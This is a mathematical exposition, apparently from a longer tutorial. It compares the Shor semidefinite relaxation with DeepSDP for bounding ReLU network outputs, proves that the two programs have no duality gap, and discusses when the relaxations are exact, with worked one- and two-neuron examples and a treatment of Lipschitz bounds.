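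The matrix does come from a mixture of two points. It equals 9/16 of vvᵀ for v = (1, 2, 2) plus 7/16 of vvᵀ for v = (1, −2, 0), so it is positive semidefinite. The same two points kept the certificate from going below 9/8. The interval expression (x + 5)(1 − x) is negative at the first point and positive at the second, and its weighted average is zero. The mixture is feasible in the relaxation because the interval constraint is enforced only on average.

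More generally, any positive semidefinite V with V[1] = 1 lists the average values and average products of some random vector (x, z), and each constraint of the relaxation constrains those averages. A network evaluated at one input has no randomness, so the original problem requires the covariance matrix of (x, z) to be zero. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) attributes the relaxation gap to the fact that the relaxation requires this matrix only to be positive semidefinite.

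### Dot products and spheres

A positive semidefinite matrix V can be written as BBᵀ, so its entries are the dot products of the rows of B. For one neuron, these rows are the vectors e, x⃗ and z⃗. The condition V[1] = 1 makes e a unit vector. If e points upwards, the entry V[x] = x⃗·e is the height of x⃗, and V[xx] is the squared length of x⃗. Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that rank one means all the vectors lie on the line through e. Without the rank condition, they can tilt away from that line.

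The constraints have simple shapes in this picture.

- The input constraint keeps x⃗ inside the ball whose diameter runs from l·e to u·e. Its centre is (l + u)e/2 and its radius is (u − l)/2.
- The equation V[zz] = V[xz] says that z⃗·(z⃗ − x⃗) = 0, so z⃗ and z⃗ − x⃗ are perpendicular. By Thales' theorem, z⃗ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to x⃗.
- The two linear inequalities require z⃗ to be at least as high as both the origin and x⃗, which leaves a cap at the top of the sphere.

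The sphere has centre x⃗/2 and radius |x⃗|/2, so its highest point has height

(V[x] + |x⃗|)/2.

If x⃗ lies along e, its length is |x| and this formula gives (x + |x|)/2, which equals max(0, x). If x⃗ tilts away from e, its length exceeds |x| and the top of the sphere rises above the graph of ReLU. The looseness at a given input value therefore depends on how long x⃗ is allowed to be, so Raghunathan and colleagues write the box as a quadratic constraint, which limits V[xx] as well as V[x].

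In this picture, the maximum for the one-neuron example is again 9/8. The input constraint gives |x⃗|² ≤ 5 − 4h for a vector of height h, so V[z] is at most (h + √(5 − 4h))/2. This expression is largest at h = 1/4, where it equals (1/4 + 2)/2 = 9/8. The relaxation and the certificate give the same bound because, with the same constraints, their programs are Lagrangian duals.

The same calculation works for any interval from l to u with u ≥ 0. If l ≥ −3u, the bound is u and therefore exact. If l < −3u, the bound is

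(u − l)²/(8|l + u|),

which grows without limit as the interval extends to the left. For x between −20 and 1 it is 2.9, although the true maximum is still 1. For x between −4 and 0 the neuron is always inactive, yet the bound is 1/2.

The triangle relaxation returns the true maximum in all these cases. On a single neuron with a single input, the Shor relaxation can never do better, since the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph. It can do worse even when the neuron is always active. With x between 0 and 1, it allows z = 3/8 at x = 1/4, while the triangle relaxation reduces to the line z = x and allows only z = 1/4. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) plotted such regions and proposed adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program as a linear constraint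 on V[z] and V[x]. They prove that the resulting bound is at least as good as both the Shor bound and the triangle bound. In the example with x between −5 and 1, the resulting bound is 1.

Splitting the input set is another remedy. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that solving the relaxation separately on each part tightens both the linear and the semidefinite bound. Cutting the interval at −3 gives a Shor bound of 1/16 on the left part and 1 on the right, and the larger of the two is exact. But each part needs its own semidefinite program, and a network with many inputs can need many parts.

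### Several layers and the role of activation bounds

An earlier semidefinite method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang covered only networks with one hidden layer. The lifted matrix extends to any number of layers. Let v = (1, x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ) contain the input and the outputs of all hidden layers, and let V replace vvᵀ as before. The ReLU constraints above apply to each layer, with xᵏ replacing x, xᵏ⁺¹ replacing z, and that layer's weights and biases. The objective is cᵀ(WᴸV[xᴸ] + bᴸ), where V[xᴸ] is the vector of entries in V that represent the last hidden layer's output.

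The spheres carry over too. A neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b has the pre-activation vector Σ wⱼx⃗ⱼ + b·e, where the x⃗ⱼ are the vectors of the previous layer. Its output vector lies on the sphere that has the pre-activation vector as a diameter. Any tilt in one layer therefore lengthens the diameters in the next.

Adding a second neuron to the one-neuron example shows the effect. Let z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, z₁). Since z₁ is never negative, z₂ equals z₁ and the network computes the same function as before. But in the relaxed solution, the vector of z₁ has height 9/8 and length 3/2, so the vector of z₂ can reach height (9/8 + 3/2)/2 = 21/16. This raises the bound from 1.125 to at least 1.31.

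Adding bounds on the activations makes the relaxation exact in this example. Interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, which becomes the constraint V[z₁z₁] ≤ V[z₁]. The vector of z₁ must then lie in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to e. Its height and length are therefore at most 1, so z₂ is at most (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Raghunathan and colleagues impose such constraints on the input and on every hidden layer except the last:

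V[xⱼᵏxⱼᵏ] ≤ (lⱼᵏ + uⱼᵏ) V[xⱼᵏ] − lⱼᵏuⱼᵏ for k = 0, …, L − 1.

The limits come from interval arithmetic, but the printed formula omits the step of applying ReLU to them. Without that step, a neuron whose pre-activation is always negative would get a negative upper limit although its output is 0, and the constraint would exclude the network's true activations.

Without limits on the hidden layers, the relaxation still has a finite maximum, but Raghunathan and colleagues found that it certified almost nothing on a trained multi-layer classifier. However, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) report in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that in deep networks the upper limits contribute to the loss of strictly feasible points, which solvers rely on.

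### Why two neurons change the comparison

The two-neuron example from the start has z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3.

Consider first what each relaxation allows at the input (0, 0), where both neurons output 0. The triangle relaxation lets z₁ and z₂ take any values between 0 and 1, independently of each other. In the Shor relaxation, x⃗₁ and x⃗₂ have height 0 and length at most 1. The pre-activation vectors are p⃗₁ = x⃗₁ + x⃗₂ and p⃗₂ = x⃗₁ − x⃗₂, and the parallelogram law gives

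|p⃗₁|² + |p⃗₂|² = 2|x⃗₁|² + 2|x⃗₂|² ≤ 4.

Each output can be at most half the length of its pre-activation vector, so z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. The relaxation therefore limits the outputs to a quarter disc, instead of the full square allowed by the triangle relaxation. For example, z₁ = 1 requires x⃗₁ = x⃗₂, which makes p⃗₂ zero and forces z₂ = 0.

The matrix entry V[x₁x₂] links the two neurons. The squared length of p⃗₁ is V[x₁x₁] + 2V[x₁x₂] + V[x₂x₂], and that of p⃗₂ is V[x₁x₁] − 2V[x₁x₂] + V[x₂x₂], so raising V[x₁x₂] loosens the limit on z₁ and tightens the limit on z₂. Both neurons depend on this entry because they share their inputs, so the relaxation links them even without DeepSDP's coupling constraint.

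Over the whole box, the two sphere tops add up to

z₁ + z₂ ≤ V[x₁] + (|p⃗₁| + |p⃗₂|)/2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The second step holds because two lengths whose squares sum to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. The relaxation attains this value when x⃗₁ = e and x⃗₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The Shor bound therefore proves the specification z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5, which the triangle relaxation could not, but it is still 0.41 above the true maximum.

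### A gap that grows with the dimension

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for random networks with one hidden layer the advantage grows with the size of the network. The m × d weight matrix W has independent entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are no biases, every input ranges over [−1, 1], and the objective is the sum of all m hidden outputs. Then the triangle bound is always at least md/2, while the Shor bound is at most

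γ(m√d + d√m)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)), where γ is a constant that does not depend on m or d. Up to a constant factor, the ratio of the two bounds is at least the square root of the smaller of m and d.

The first half of the proof needs only the input x = 0. Every pre-activation ranges over [−d, d], so the upper edge of each triangle has height d/2 at zero. All m neurons can take this value at once, for a total of md/2.

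For the Shor bound, Raghunathan and colleagues use inequalities between matrix norms. The sphere picture gives the same estimate more directly. The output vector z⃗ᵢ lies on a sphere with diameter p⃗ᵢ, so it cannot be longer than p⃗ᵢ. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Since p⃗ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼx⃗ⱼ and each x⃗ⱼ has length at most 1,

Σ|z⃗ᵢ|² ≤ Σ|p⃗ᵢ|² ≤ ‖W‖² Σ|x⃗ⱼ|² ≤ ‖W‖²d.

No vector is higher than it is long, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the m heights by √m times the square root of the left side. The result is

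Σ V[zᵢ] ≤ ‖W‖√(md).

The randomness of W affects the estimate only through ‖W‖, which is close to √m + √d for a large matrix of random signs. If all entries were +1, ‖W‖ would be √(md) and the estimate would be md. This bound would be tight, because the input with all coordinates equal to 1 produces exactly md.

With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the triangle bound is at least 50 million and the Shor bound is at most about 2 million. As these networks grow, the triangle bound gets further from the true maximum, while the Shor bound stays within a constant factor of it because some inputs reach totals of the same order as the bound. A random input of +1s and −1s gives pre-activations of typical size √d, so the total is of order m√d. Choosing each input's sign to match the sum of its column in W gives a total of order d√m.

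The assumptions suit the Shor relaxation well. Every neuron can switch, and its pre-activation range is symmetric about zero, where the triangle is tallest for its width. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) gives a general limit on the triangle relaxation's error for one layer,

Σ max(0, cᵢ)·(−lᵢuᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the pre-activation bounds. For the random sign networks this limit is md/2, and the actual error approaches it as m and d grow. A trained network can be far from this extreme. In one classifier that its developers had trained with a linear relaxation, Raghunathan and colleagues found that only about 20% of the hidden neurons switched for a typical image, compared with 75% in a classifier trained by another method. The triangle relaxation is exact on neurons that do not switch, so it loses less on the first network.

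A square-root factor also appears when the input set is a ball, for a different reason. Neuron-by-neuron methods enclose the ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds directly on the ball. For a single ReLU layer z = max(0, x) and a ball centred at zero, they prove that the constant term of their bound is the best possible for its slope and up to √n times smaller than the usual one. On the unit disc, for example, the usual upper bound on max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and theirs is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/√2. The usual bound reaches about 1.71 on the disc, while theirs reaches √2 ≈ 1.41, the true maximum of the sum.

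## When the DeepSDP and Shor bounds are equal

For one neuron with an input between −5 and 1, the DeepSDP certificate and the Shor relaxation both gave the bound 9/8. More generally, the two programs have equal optimal values for every ReLU network if they use the same constraints and the input set is a box or an ellipsoid. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) state in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is the Lagrangian dual of the lifted program. This alone doesn't prove equality, because a semidefinite program and its dual can have different optimal values.

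### From the Shor relaxation to DeepSDP

The notation V[·] extends from single entries to any quadratic expression q. To get V[q], we write q in terms of the inputs and activations, then replace each product, variable and constant with its entry in V. The result is linear in V, and it equals the ordinary value of q when V = vvᵀ.

The Shor relaxation maximises V[cᵀf] over V ⪰ 0, subject to the constraints in the left column of this table. DeepSDP has one multiplier for each constraint.

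| Constraint in the Shor relaxation | Multiplier in DeepSDP | Sign of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| V[(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ)] ≥ 0 (box input) | γⱼ | nonnegative |
| V[1 − ‖Ax + b‖²] ≥ 0 (ellipsoidal input) | μ | nonnegative |
| V[zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ)] = 0 | λᵢ | either |
| V[zᵢ − sᵢ] ≥ 0 | νᵢ | nonnegative |
| V[zᵢ] ≥ 0 | ηᵢ | nonnegative |
| V[(zᵢ − zⱼ)((sᵢ − sⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ))] ≥ 0 (optional coupling) | λᵢⱼ | nonnegative |
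| V[(zᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − zᵢ)] ≥ 0 (optional activation limits) | δᵢ | nonnegative |
| V[1] = 1 | d | either |

The Lagrangian is the objective plus each constraint's expression times its multiplier. For a box and the basic ReLU constraints it is

V[cᵀf] + Σ γⱼV[(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ)] − Σ λᵢV[zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ)] + Σ νᵢV[zᵢ − sᵢ] + Σ ηᵢV[zᵢ] + d(1 − V[1]).

Let M be DeepSDP's matrix M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S), and let ⟨M, V⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of M and V. The Lagrangian then equals

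d + ½⟨M, V⟩,

where the ½ cancels the factor 2 in DeepSDP's matrices.

We form the dual program by fixing the multipliers and maximising the Lagrangian over all V ⪰ 0, ignoring the other constraints. Every V ⪰ 0 is a sum of matrices wwᵀ, and ⟨M, wwᵀ⟩ = wᵀMw. If M ⪯ 0, then ⟨M, V⟩ is never positive, so the Lagrangian reaches its maximum, d, at V = 0. Otherwise some w has wᵀMw > 0, and the Lagrangian at V = t·wwᵀ grows without limit as t increases. The best upper bound of this kind is therefore the smallest d for which M ⪯ 0, and finding it is the DeepSDP problem.

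Azuma and colleagues derive the same pairing, with the coupling constraints on both sides, but they write λᵢ ≥ 0 although the matching constraint is an equation. With only the basic constraints, this restriction has no effect, because the diagonal entry of M for neuron i is −2λᵢ and M ⪯ 0 already forces λᵢ ≥ 0. Coupling constraints and activation limits add terms to that entry, so a negative λᵢ can be feasible, and forbidding it might loosen the bound.

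For the same reason, the relaxation in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) is as tight with the inequality zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 0 as with the equation. The paper calls the lifted program and the Lagrangian program the primal and dual forms of Shor's relaxation. In that terminology, DeepSDP is itself a Shor relaxation.

### What one feasible point proves about the other program

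Take any V that is feasible for the Shor relaxation and any multipliers that are feasible for DeepSDP. Since V[1] = 1, the two expressions for the Lagrangian give

d − V[cᵀf] = (sum of multipliers times constraint expressions) − ½⟨M, V⟩.

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so d is at least V[cᵀf]. By this weak duality, every feasible DeepSDP point gives an upper bound on the Shor value.

The inequality also means that DeepSDP cannot certify a bound smaller than the value of any feasible Shor matrix. In the one-neuron example, the rank-two matrix has value 9/8, so DeepSDP cannot certify a bound below 9/8.

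If the two values are equal, every term on the right must be zero. In the one-neuron certificate, the leftover square (y − x/2 − 1)² is zero at (2, 2) and (−2, 0), the two points whose mixture forms the optimal V.

The two-neuron example, with s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂, had the Shor bound 1 + √2 on t = z₁ + z₂. A DeepSDP certificate for the same number is the identity

1 + √2 − t = ¼(2 + √2)(1 − x₁²) + ¼√2(1 − x₂²) − ½√2[z₁(z₁ − s₁) + z₂(z₂ − s₂)] + R,

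where R is the sum of squares

¼(2 + √2)(x₁ − (√2 − 1)t)² + ½(√2 − 1)(t − 1 − √2)² + ¼√2(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)².

The multipliers are γ₁ = ¼(2 + √2), γ₂ = ¼√2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = ½√2, and all the others are zero.

### Why no gap remains

The proof that the values always agree has two parts. The first constructs a strictly feasible point for DeepSDP, which is a set of multipliers that makes M negative definite and in which every sign-restricted multiplier is strictly positive.

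Give all input coordinates the same multiplier γ and all neurons in hidden layer k the same equality multiplier ρₖ. Set the remaining multipliers to zero for now. The quadratic part of ½vᵀMv is then

−γ|x⁰|² − Σ ρₖ|xᵏ|² + Σ ρₖ xᵏ·(Wᵏ⁻¹xᵏ⁻¹),

where k runs from 1 to L. Only the last sum can be positive. Because a·b ≤ ½|a|² + ½|b|², each of its terms is at most

½ρₖ|xᵏ|² + ½ρₖ‖Wᵏ⁻¹‖²|xᵏ⁻¹|²,

where ‖W‖ is again the largest stretching factor of W. Half of the negative term −ρₖ|xᵏ|² cancels the first part. The multiplier of the preceding layer has to be large enough to cancel the second part, so the multipliers grow from the last layer back to the input:

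ρ_L = 1,

ρₖ = 1 + ρₖ₊₁‖Wᵏ‖² for k = L − 1, …, 1,

γ = ½(1 + ρ₁‖W⁰‖²).

With this choice, the quadratic part is at most −½(|x⁰|² + … + |xᴸ|²). The remaining terms are a linear term g·(x⁰, …, xᴸ) and a constant κ − d. The quadratic and linear parts add up to at most ½|g|², so M is negative definite whenever d > κ + ½|g|². M stays negative definite if all the other sign-restricted multipliers are raised from zero to a small enough positive number, because its eigenvalues change only slightly.

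For the one-neuron example, this recipe gives ρ₁ = γ = 1 and any d above 13.5. These values of d are useless as bounds on y, but the proof only requires that such a point exists.

An ellipsoid contributes −μ|Ax⁰|² instead of −γ|x⁰|². The matrix A is invertible because the ellipsoid is bounded, so a large enough μ has the same effect. The argument also works for a bounded polytope Hx ≤ h described by products of pairs of its inequalities. Because the polytope is bounded, there are positive weights αᵢ such that Σ αᵢHᵢ = 0, where Hᵢ is the i-th row of H. Multiplying the product of inequalities i and j by αᵢαⱼ and adding over all pairs gives the quadratic part −½Σ αᵢ²(Hᵢx)², which is negative for every x ≠ 0.

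The second part of the proof compares the optimal values. For any input x in X, running the network gives a matrix vvᵀ that is feasible for the Shor relaxation, so by weak duality every feasible d is at least cᵀf(x). Since DeepSDP is also strictly feasible, its optimal value d* is finite. The conic duality theorem (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization*, 2001) then implies that the dual program attains its optimum and that the two values are equal.

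A separating hyperplane argument shows why the theorem holds here. Consider all matrices M that DeepSDP can form with d < d* and any choice of the other multipliers. None of them is negative definite, because d* is the optimal value. This set and the set of negative definite matrices are both convex, so a hyperplane separates them. Its normal is a nonzero matrix V ⪰ 0 with ⟨M, V⟩ ≥ 0 for every M in the first set.

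This V satisfies all the Shor constraints apart from V[1] = 1, because if it violated one, increasing the corresponding multiplier would eventually make ⟨M, V⟩ negative. Setting all multipliers except d to zero shows that V[cᵀf] ≥ d·V[1] for every d < d*, so V[cᵀf] ≥ d*·V[1]. If V[1] is positive, dividing V by V[1] gives a feasible Shor matrix whose value is at least d*. By weak duality, its value is exactly d*.

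Strict feasibility excludes the remaining case, V[1] = 0. If V[1] were 0, ⟨M, V⟩ would not depend on d, so it would also be nonnegative for the strictly feasible M. But that M is negative definite and V ⪰ 0 is nonzero, so ⟨M, V⟩ is negative.

So the Shor relaxation attains its maximum, which equals the DeepSDP value. Ueda and colleagues also show that the maximum exists by a different argument. They bound the trace of each layer's block of V by (1 + T)‖(b, W)‖², where T is the bound for the preceding layer and ‖(b, W)‖² is the sum of the squares of the layer's weights and biases. The feasible matrices therefore form a closed and bounded set.

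The proof does not require a strictly feasible point on the Shor side. Ueda and colleagues quote a version of the duality theorem that requires one on each side. The lemma that Azuma and colleagues use assumes that both programs have optimal solutions and that the dual's optimal solutions form a bounded set. The two values are equal even without these assumptions.

The proof also holds if we add any finite number of valid quadratic constraints to both programs. A real run of the network still gives a feasible Shor matrix, and M stays negative definite if the multipliers for the new constraints are positive but small enough. Any difference between the true optimal values of DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation therefore comes from constraints that only one of them has.

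The proof needs the quadratic description of the input set. With linear limits instead, DeepSDP had no feasible point in the one-neuron example. The Shor program then has no limit on V[xx], so V[z] can grow without limit. The two programs still agree in the sense that neither gives a bound.

### A bound without a best certificate

Although the Shor relaxation always attains its maximum, DeepSDP may only approach its minimum. The simplest example is to maximise y subject to y² ≤ 0. The only feasible value is y = 0, and the Shor relaxation also returns 0. A certificate for y ≤ d needs a multiplier μ ≥ 0 with

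d − y + μy² ≥ 0 for all y.

The left side is smallest at y = 1/(2μ), where it equals d − 1/(4μ), so the condition is dμ ≥ ¼. Proving y ≤ 0.001 requires μ ≥ 250, and proving y ≤ 0.000001 requires μ ≥ 250,000. No finite μ is large enough to prove y ≤ 0, but d can be made arbitrarily close to 0, so the optimal value of the dual is still 0 and there is no gap.

The same thing can happen in a network. Let z = max(0, x) with x between −4 and 0, so that z is always 0, and add the activation limits l = u = 0. They give the constraint −z² ≥ 0, and DeepSDP has to satisfy

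d − z + γx(x + 4) + λz(z − x) − ν(z − x) − ηz + δz² ≥ 0 for all x and z.

If d were 0, the left side would be 0 at x = z = 0, so its slope there would also have to be 0. But its slope in the z direction is −1 − ν − η, which is negative when ν and η are nonnegative. DeepSDP therefore cannot prove the bound 0, although it can prove every positive bound d by taking δ = 1/(4d).

This case is simple to fix because the neuron is always inactive, so its multiplier η may have either sign. Setting η = −1 and all other multipliers to zero proves z ≤ 0. Deleting the neuron, as Ueda and colleagues do whenever its computed upper limit is zero, also solves the problem.

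In both examples the Shor relaxation has no strictly feasible point, because a diagonal entry of V must be zero. When the relaxation does have a strictly feasible point, which is less common in deep networks, the conic duality theorem applies with the roles of the two programs exchanged, and DeepSDP also attains its optimum.

### Why published bounds differ

The advantage that Fazlyab and colleagues reported over the lifted relaxation probably comes at least partly from the coupling constraints, which the lifted relaxation lacked. It cannot come from solving the dual instead of the primal. In their experiments, coupling across layers was very effective, but they saw no loss when they removed coupling within layers.

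The two-neuron example fits the first observation. At the optimal Shor solution, z⃗₁ − z⃗₂ is x⃗₂ and the difference between the pre-activation vectors is 2x⃗₂. The coupling expression is then x⃗₂·(2x⃗₂ − x⃗₂) = 1, so the solution satisfies the coupling constraint. Adding the constraint therefore leaves the bound at 1 + √2.

Known limits on the activations can also make the bounds differ, and either bound can be the tighter one. Raghunathan and colleagues use these limits as quadratic constraints on the hidden layers, whereas DeepSDP uses them in its local constraints to let some multipliers take either sign. In the Shor relaxation, a multiplier with a free sign corresponds to an equation instead of an inequality, such as V[zᵢ] = V[sᵢ] for a neuron that is always active.

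Allowing ν to be negative can change the bound. Let z = max(0, x) be the output for an input x between 0 and 1, and consider the specification z − x ≤ d. The true maximum of z − x is 0, because z = x on this interval. With only the basic constraints, both programs return 1/8, which the Shor relaxation attains at V[x] = 1/4 and V[z] = 3/8. If ν may be negative, DeepSDP can prove z − x ≤ 0 with ν = −1. Adding V[z] = V[x] to the Shor relaxation gives the same bound. If only one program uses the fact that z = x, comparing their bounds measures the preprocessing as well as the relaxation.

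The limits also depend on the method used to compute them. Fazlyab and colleagues used interval arithmetic, while Ueda and colleagues used α-CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network. Two otherwise identical programs can therefore have different values of lᵢ and uᵢ, and may differ in which neurons they classify as able to switch.

The choice between exact descriptions of ReLU, which changed the DeepSDP bound earlier, matters for the Shor relaxation too. Wang, Jha and Dvijotham give a description with an extra variable a for the active or inactive state of the neuron, where

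a(a − 1) = 0, (a − ½)s ≥ 0 and z = as.

For an input between −5 and 1, the Shor relaxation of this description gives the same upper bound on z as before, 9/8. But its lower bound is −5/2, while the usual description gives the exact value, 0. At s = −5, the relaxation allows a to average ½, which makes z = −5/2, and the new description doesn't require z to be nonnegative. Adding z ≥ 0 would be redundant in the original quadratic program, but it raises the relaxation's lower bound to 0.

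Finally, solvers return approximate solutions, so the computed bounds may differ, or even appear in the wrong order, although the exact optimal values are equal. Ueda and colleagues found that MOSEK, the commercial solver that Fazlyab and colleagues had used, could return solutions that slightly violated equality constraints. A slightly infeasible matrix V can have a value above the true Shor optimum, and slightly infeasible multipliers can come with a d below it. The problem is likely to be worse when DeepSDP does not attain its optimum, because the multipliers have to grow as the solver approaches the best bound.

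### The same duality for Lipschitz constants

A similar pair of programs bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, introduced a certificate called LipSDP. It follows the DeepSDP recipe but applies the constraints to changes in the activations. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ uᵢzᵢ. If an input change Δx changes the pre-activations by Δsᵢ and the outputs of the neurons by Δzᵢ, the slope limits of ReLU give Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≤ 0. LipSDP looks for multipliers τᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest ζ such that

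ζ|Δx|² − (Σ uᵢΔzᵢ)² + 2Σ τᵢΔzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δzᵢ. The output then changes by at most √ζ times the length of Δx.

In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) treat each neuron as a switch aᵢ that is 0 or 1 and maximise the length of the gradient Σ aᵢuᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the i-th row of the weight matrix. The maximum can exceed the Lipschitz constant, because some combinations of switches may not occur for any input. They relax this problem by replacing the switches with vectors, and show that LipSDP is the dual of a relaxation of an equivalent quadratic program.

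This does not yet show that the two bounds are equal, because equivalent quadratic programs can have different relaxations. The sphere picture completes the argument. Let p⃗ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼx⃗ⱼ, where the vectors x⃗ⱼ now represent the input change and their squared lengths add up to 1.

- In the relaxation with switches, the vector a⃗ᵢ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the unit vector e, and the objective is Σ uᵢ a⃗ᵢ·p⃗ᵢ.
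- In the relaxation dual to LipSDP, the vector z⃗ᵢ lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to p⃗ᵢ, and the objective is Σ uᵢ z⃗ᵢ·e.

Both dot products range from (p⃗ᵢ·e − |p⃗ᵢ|)/2 to (p⃗ᵢ·e + |p⃗ᵢ|)/2, so the two relaxations have the same maximum. LipSDP also has this value, because large multipliers τᵢ and an even larger ζ make it strictly feasible.

Wang and colleagues write the relaxation with switches using variables that are −1 or 1. Its only constraints are then V ⪰ 0 and ones on the diagonal of V, so the identity matrix is a strictly feasible point and the Lagrangian dual always attains its optimum. DeepSDP has no such guarantee, because the lifted program for verification can lack a strictly feasible point.

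Wang and colleagues also compared the lifted and dual programs on trained digit classifiers. For perturbations measured by the largest change in any pixel, the two programs gave the same bound, 185.18 with 16 hidden neurons and 425.04 with 256. Exhaustive search over the switches gave 175.24 for the smaller network, so equal bounds are not necessarily exact. On the larger network, the lifted program took an average of 70.9 seconds per class and the dual took 976 seconds, although these times depend on the solver and the implementation.

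The dual bound is guaranteed only if the constraints are true. LipSDP also has a version with coupling constraints, and Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration by Pauli and co-workers that it can fail to give an upper bound. The coupling constraint can be false for changes between two inputs, as the earlier example with changes of 1 and 0 showed. The lifted program then excludes changes that occur in the network, so its maximum can fall below the true value and the dual program can certify a bound that is too small.

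## Theorems on when the bound is exact

The DeepSDP and Shor bounds agree because the duality gap between the two programs is zero, but both can still exceed the true worst case. This excess, called the relaxation gap, is 1/8 for one neuron with an input between −5 and 1. Several theorems describe networks for which the relaxation gap is zero, so that the bound is exact.

### Rank one and collinearity

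The Shor relaxation is exact if and only if at least one of its optimal matrices has rank one. A rank-one optimal matrix V comes from a single allowed input, so the network attains the bound at that input. Conversely, if the bound is exact, any worst-case input gives a rank-one optimal matrix vvᵀ.

To test whether all the vectors in the sphere picture are collinear with e, it is enough to check the input vectors. If a neuron's pre-activation vector lies on the line through e, the constraints z⃗·e ≥ 0 and z⃗·e ≥ s⃗·e leave only the top of its sphere, which lies on the same line. Zhang uses this argument layer by layer. A vector is collinear with e when its length equals the absolute value of its height, so V has rank one exactly when

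V[xⱼxⱼ] = V[xⱼ]² for every input coordinate j.

For the digit classifier these are 784 equations, however many hidden neurons the network has.

An exact relaxation can also have optimal matrices of higher rank. One example is f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, for x between −1 and 1. If x⃗ has height h and length ℓ, the tops of the two spheres have heights (h + ℓ)/2 and (−h + ℓ)/2. These heights add up to ℓ, which is at most 1, so the bound equals the true maximum of f. The inputs 1 and −1 both reach this maximum, so the average of their matrices is also optimal, and it has rank two.

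Interior-point solvers converge to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, so in this example they return one of rank two. For this reason, Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if its optimal matrix is unique and has rank one. Azuma and colleagues require only that some optimal matrix has rank one, which is equivalent to a zero relaxation gap.

The average matrix has V[x] = 0, and the network's output at the input 0 is 0, its lowest value, so finding the worst-case inputs requires decomposing the matrix. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an exact relaxation whose solution does not have rank one, and recovers several worst-case inputs from its factors. In general, if V is a weighted average of matrices vvᵀ that all come from actual runs of the network, its value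 is an average of actual outputs and cannot exceed the true maximum. But V has many decompositions, and most do not consist of network runs.

### One neuron, and neurons that share no inputs

For a single neuron z = max(0, x + b), Azuma and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if the centre of the input interval is at least −b. Their proof first finds the best z⃗ for a given x⃗, then shows that the best x⃗ is collinear with e.

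The sphere picture gives a short version of this proof. Let p⃗ = x⃗ + b·e be the pre-activation vector. It lies in a ball whose centre is at height c on the line through e, and the top of the neuron's sphere has height

(p⃗·e + |p⃗|)/2.

The theorem requires c ≥ 0. The highest point of the ball is then also the point farthest from the origin, so it maximises both terms. If c is negative, the farthest point is the lowest one, so different vectors maximise the two terms.

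The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when b = 0, the bound is exact on the interval from −3 to 1, whose centre is −1, but the theorem does not cover this interval.

Azuma and colleagues extend the result to one hidden layer with a box as input set and a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron has its own input. Restricting V to the rows for one neuron gives a feasible matrix for that neuron's relaxation, so the bound for the whole layer is at most the sum of the single-neuron bounds. If all the single-neuron bounds are exact, the layer's bound is too, because all the inputs can take their worst-case values at once.

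This argument requires each neuron to satisfy the centre condition. The proof of the theorem (5.8) uses the condition, but the printed statement omits it. Without it the statement is false. A single neuron with an input between −5 and 1 is a counterexample, since it also counts as a layer with diagonal weights.

Few practical networks have this form, because the neurons of an ordinary layer share their inputs. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) begins to address shared inputs. It represents the neurons that can switch as nodes of a graph and joins two of them if they share an input. Diagonal weights give a graph without edges. Its theorem allows each neuron to share inputs with at most one other neuron, if each such pair also satisfies a condition on its weights.

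The theorem concerns a larger semidefinite program from the second level of a hierarchy of relaxations. The basic relaxation can fail on a single pair, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

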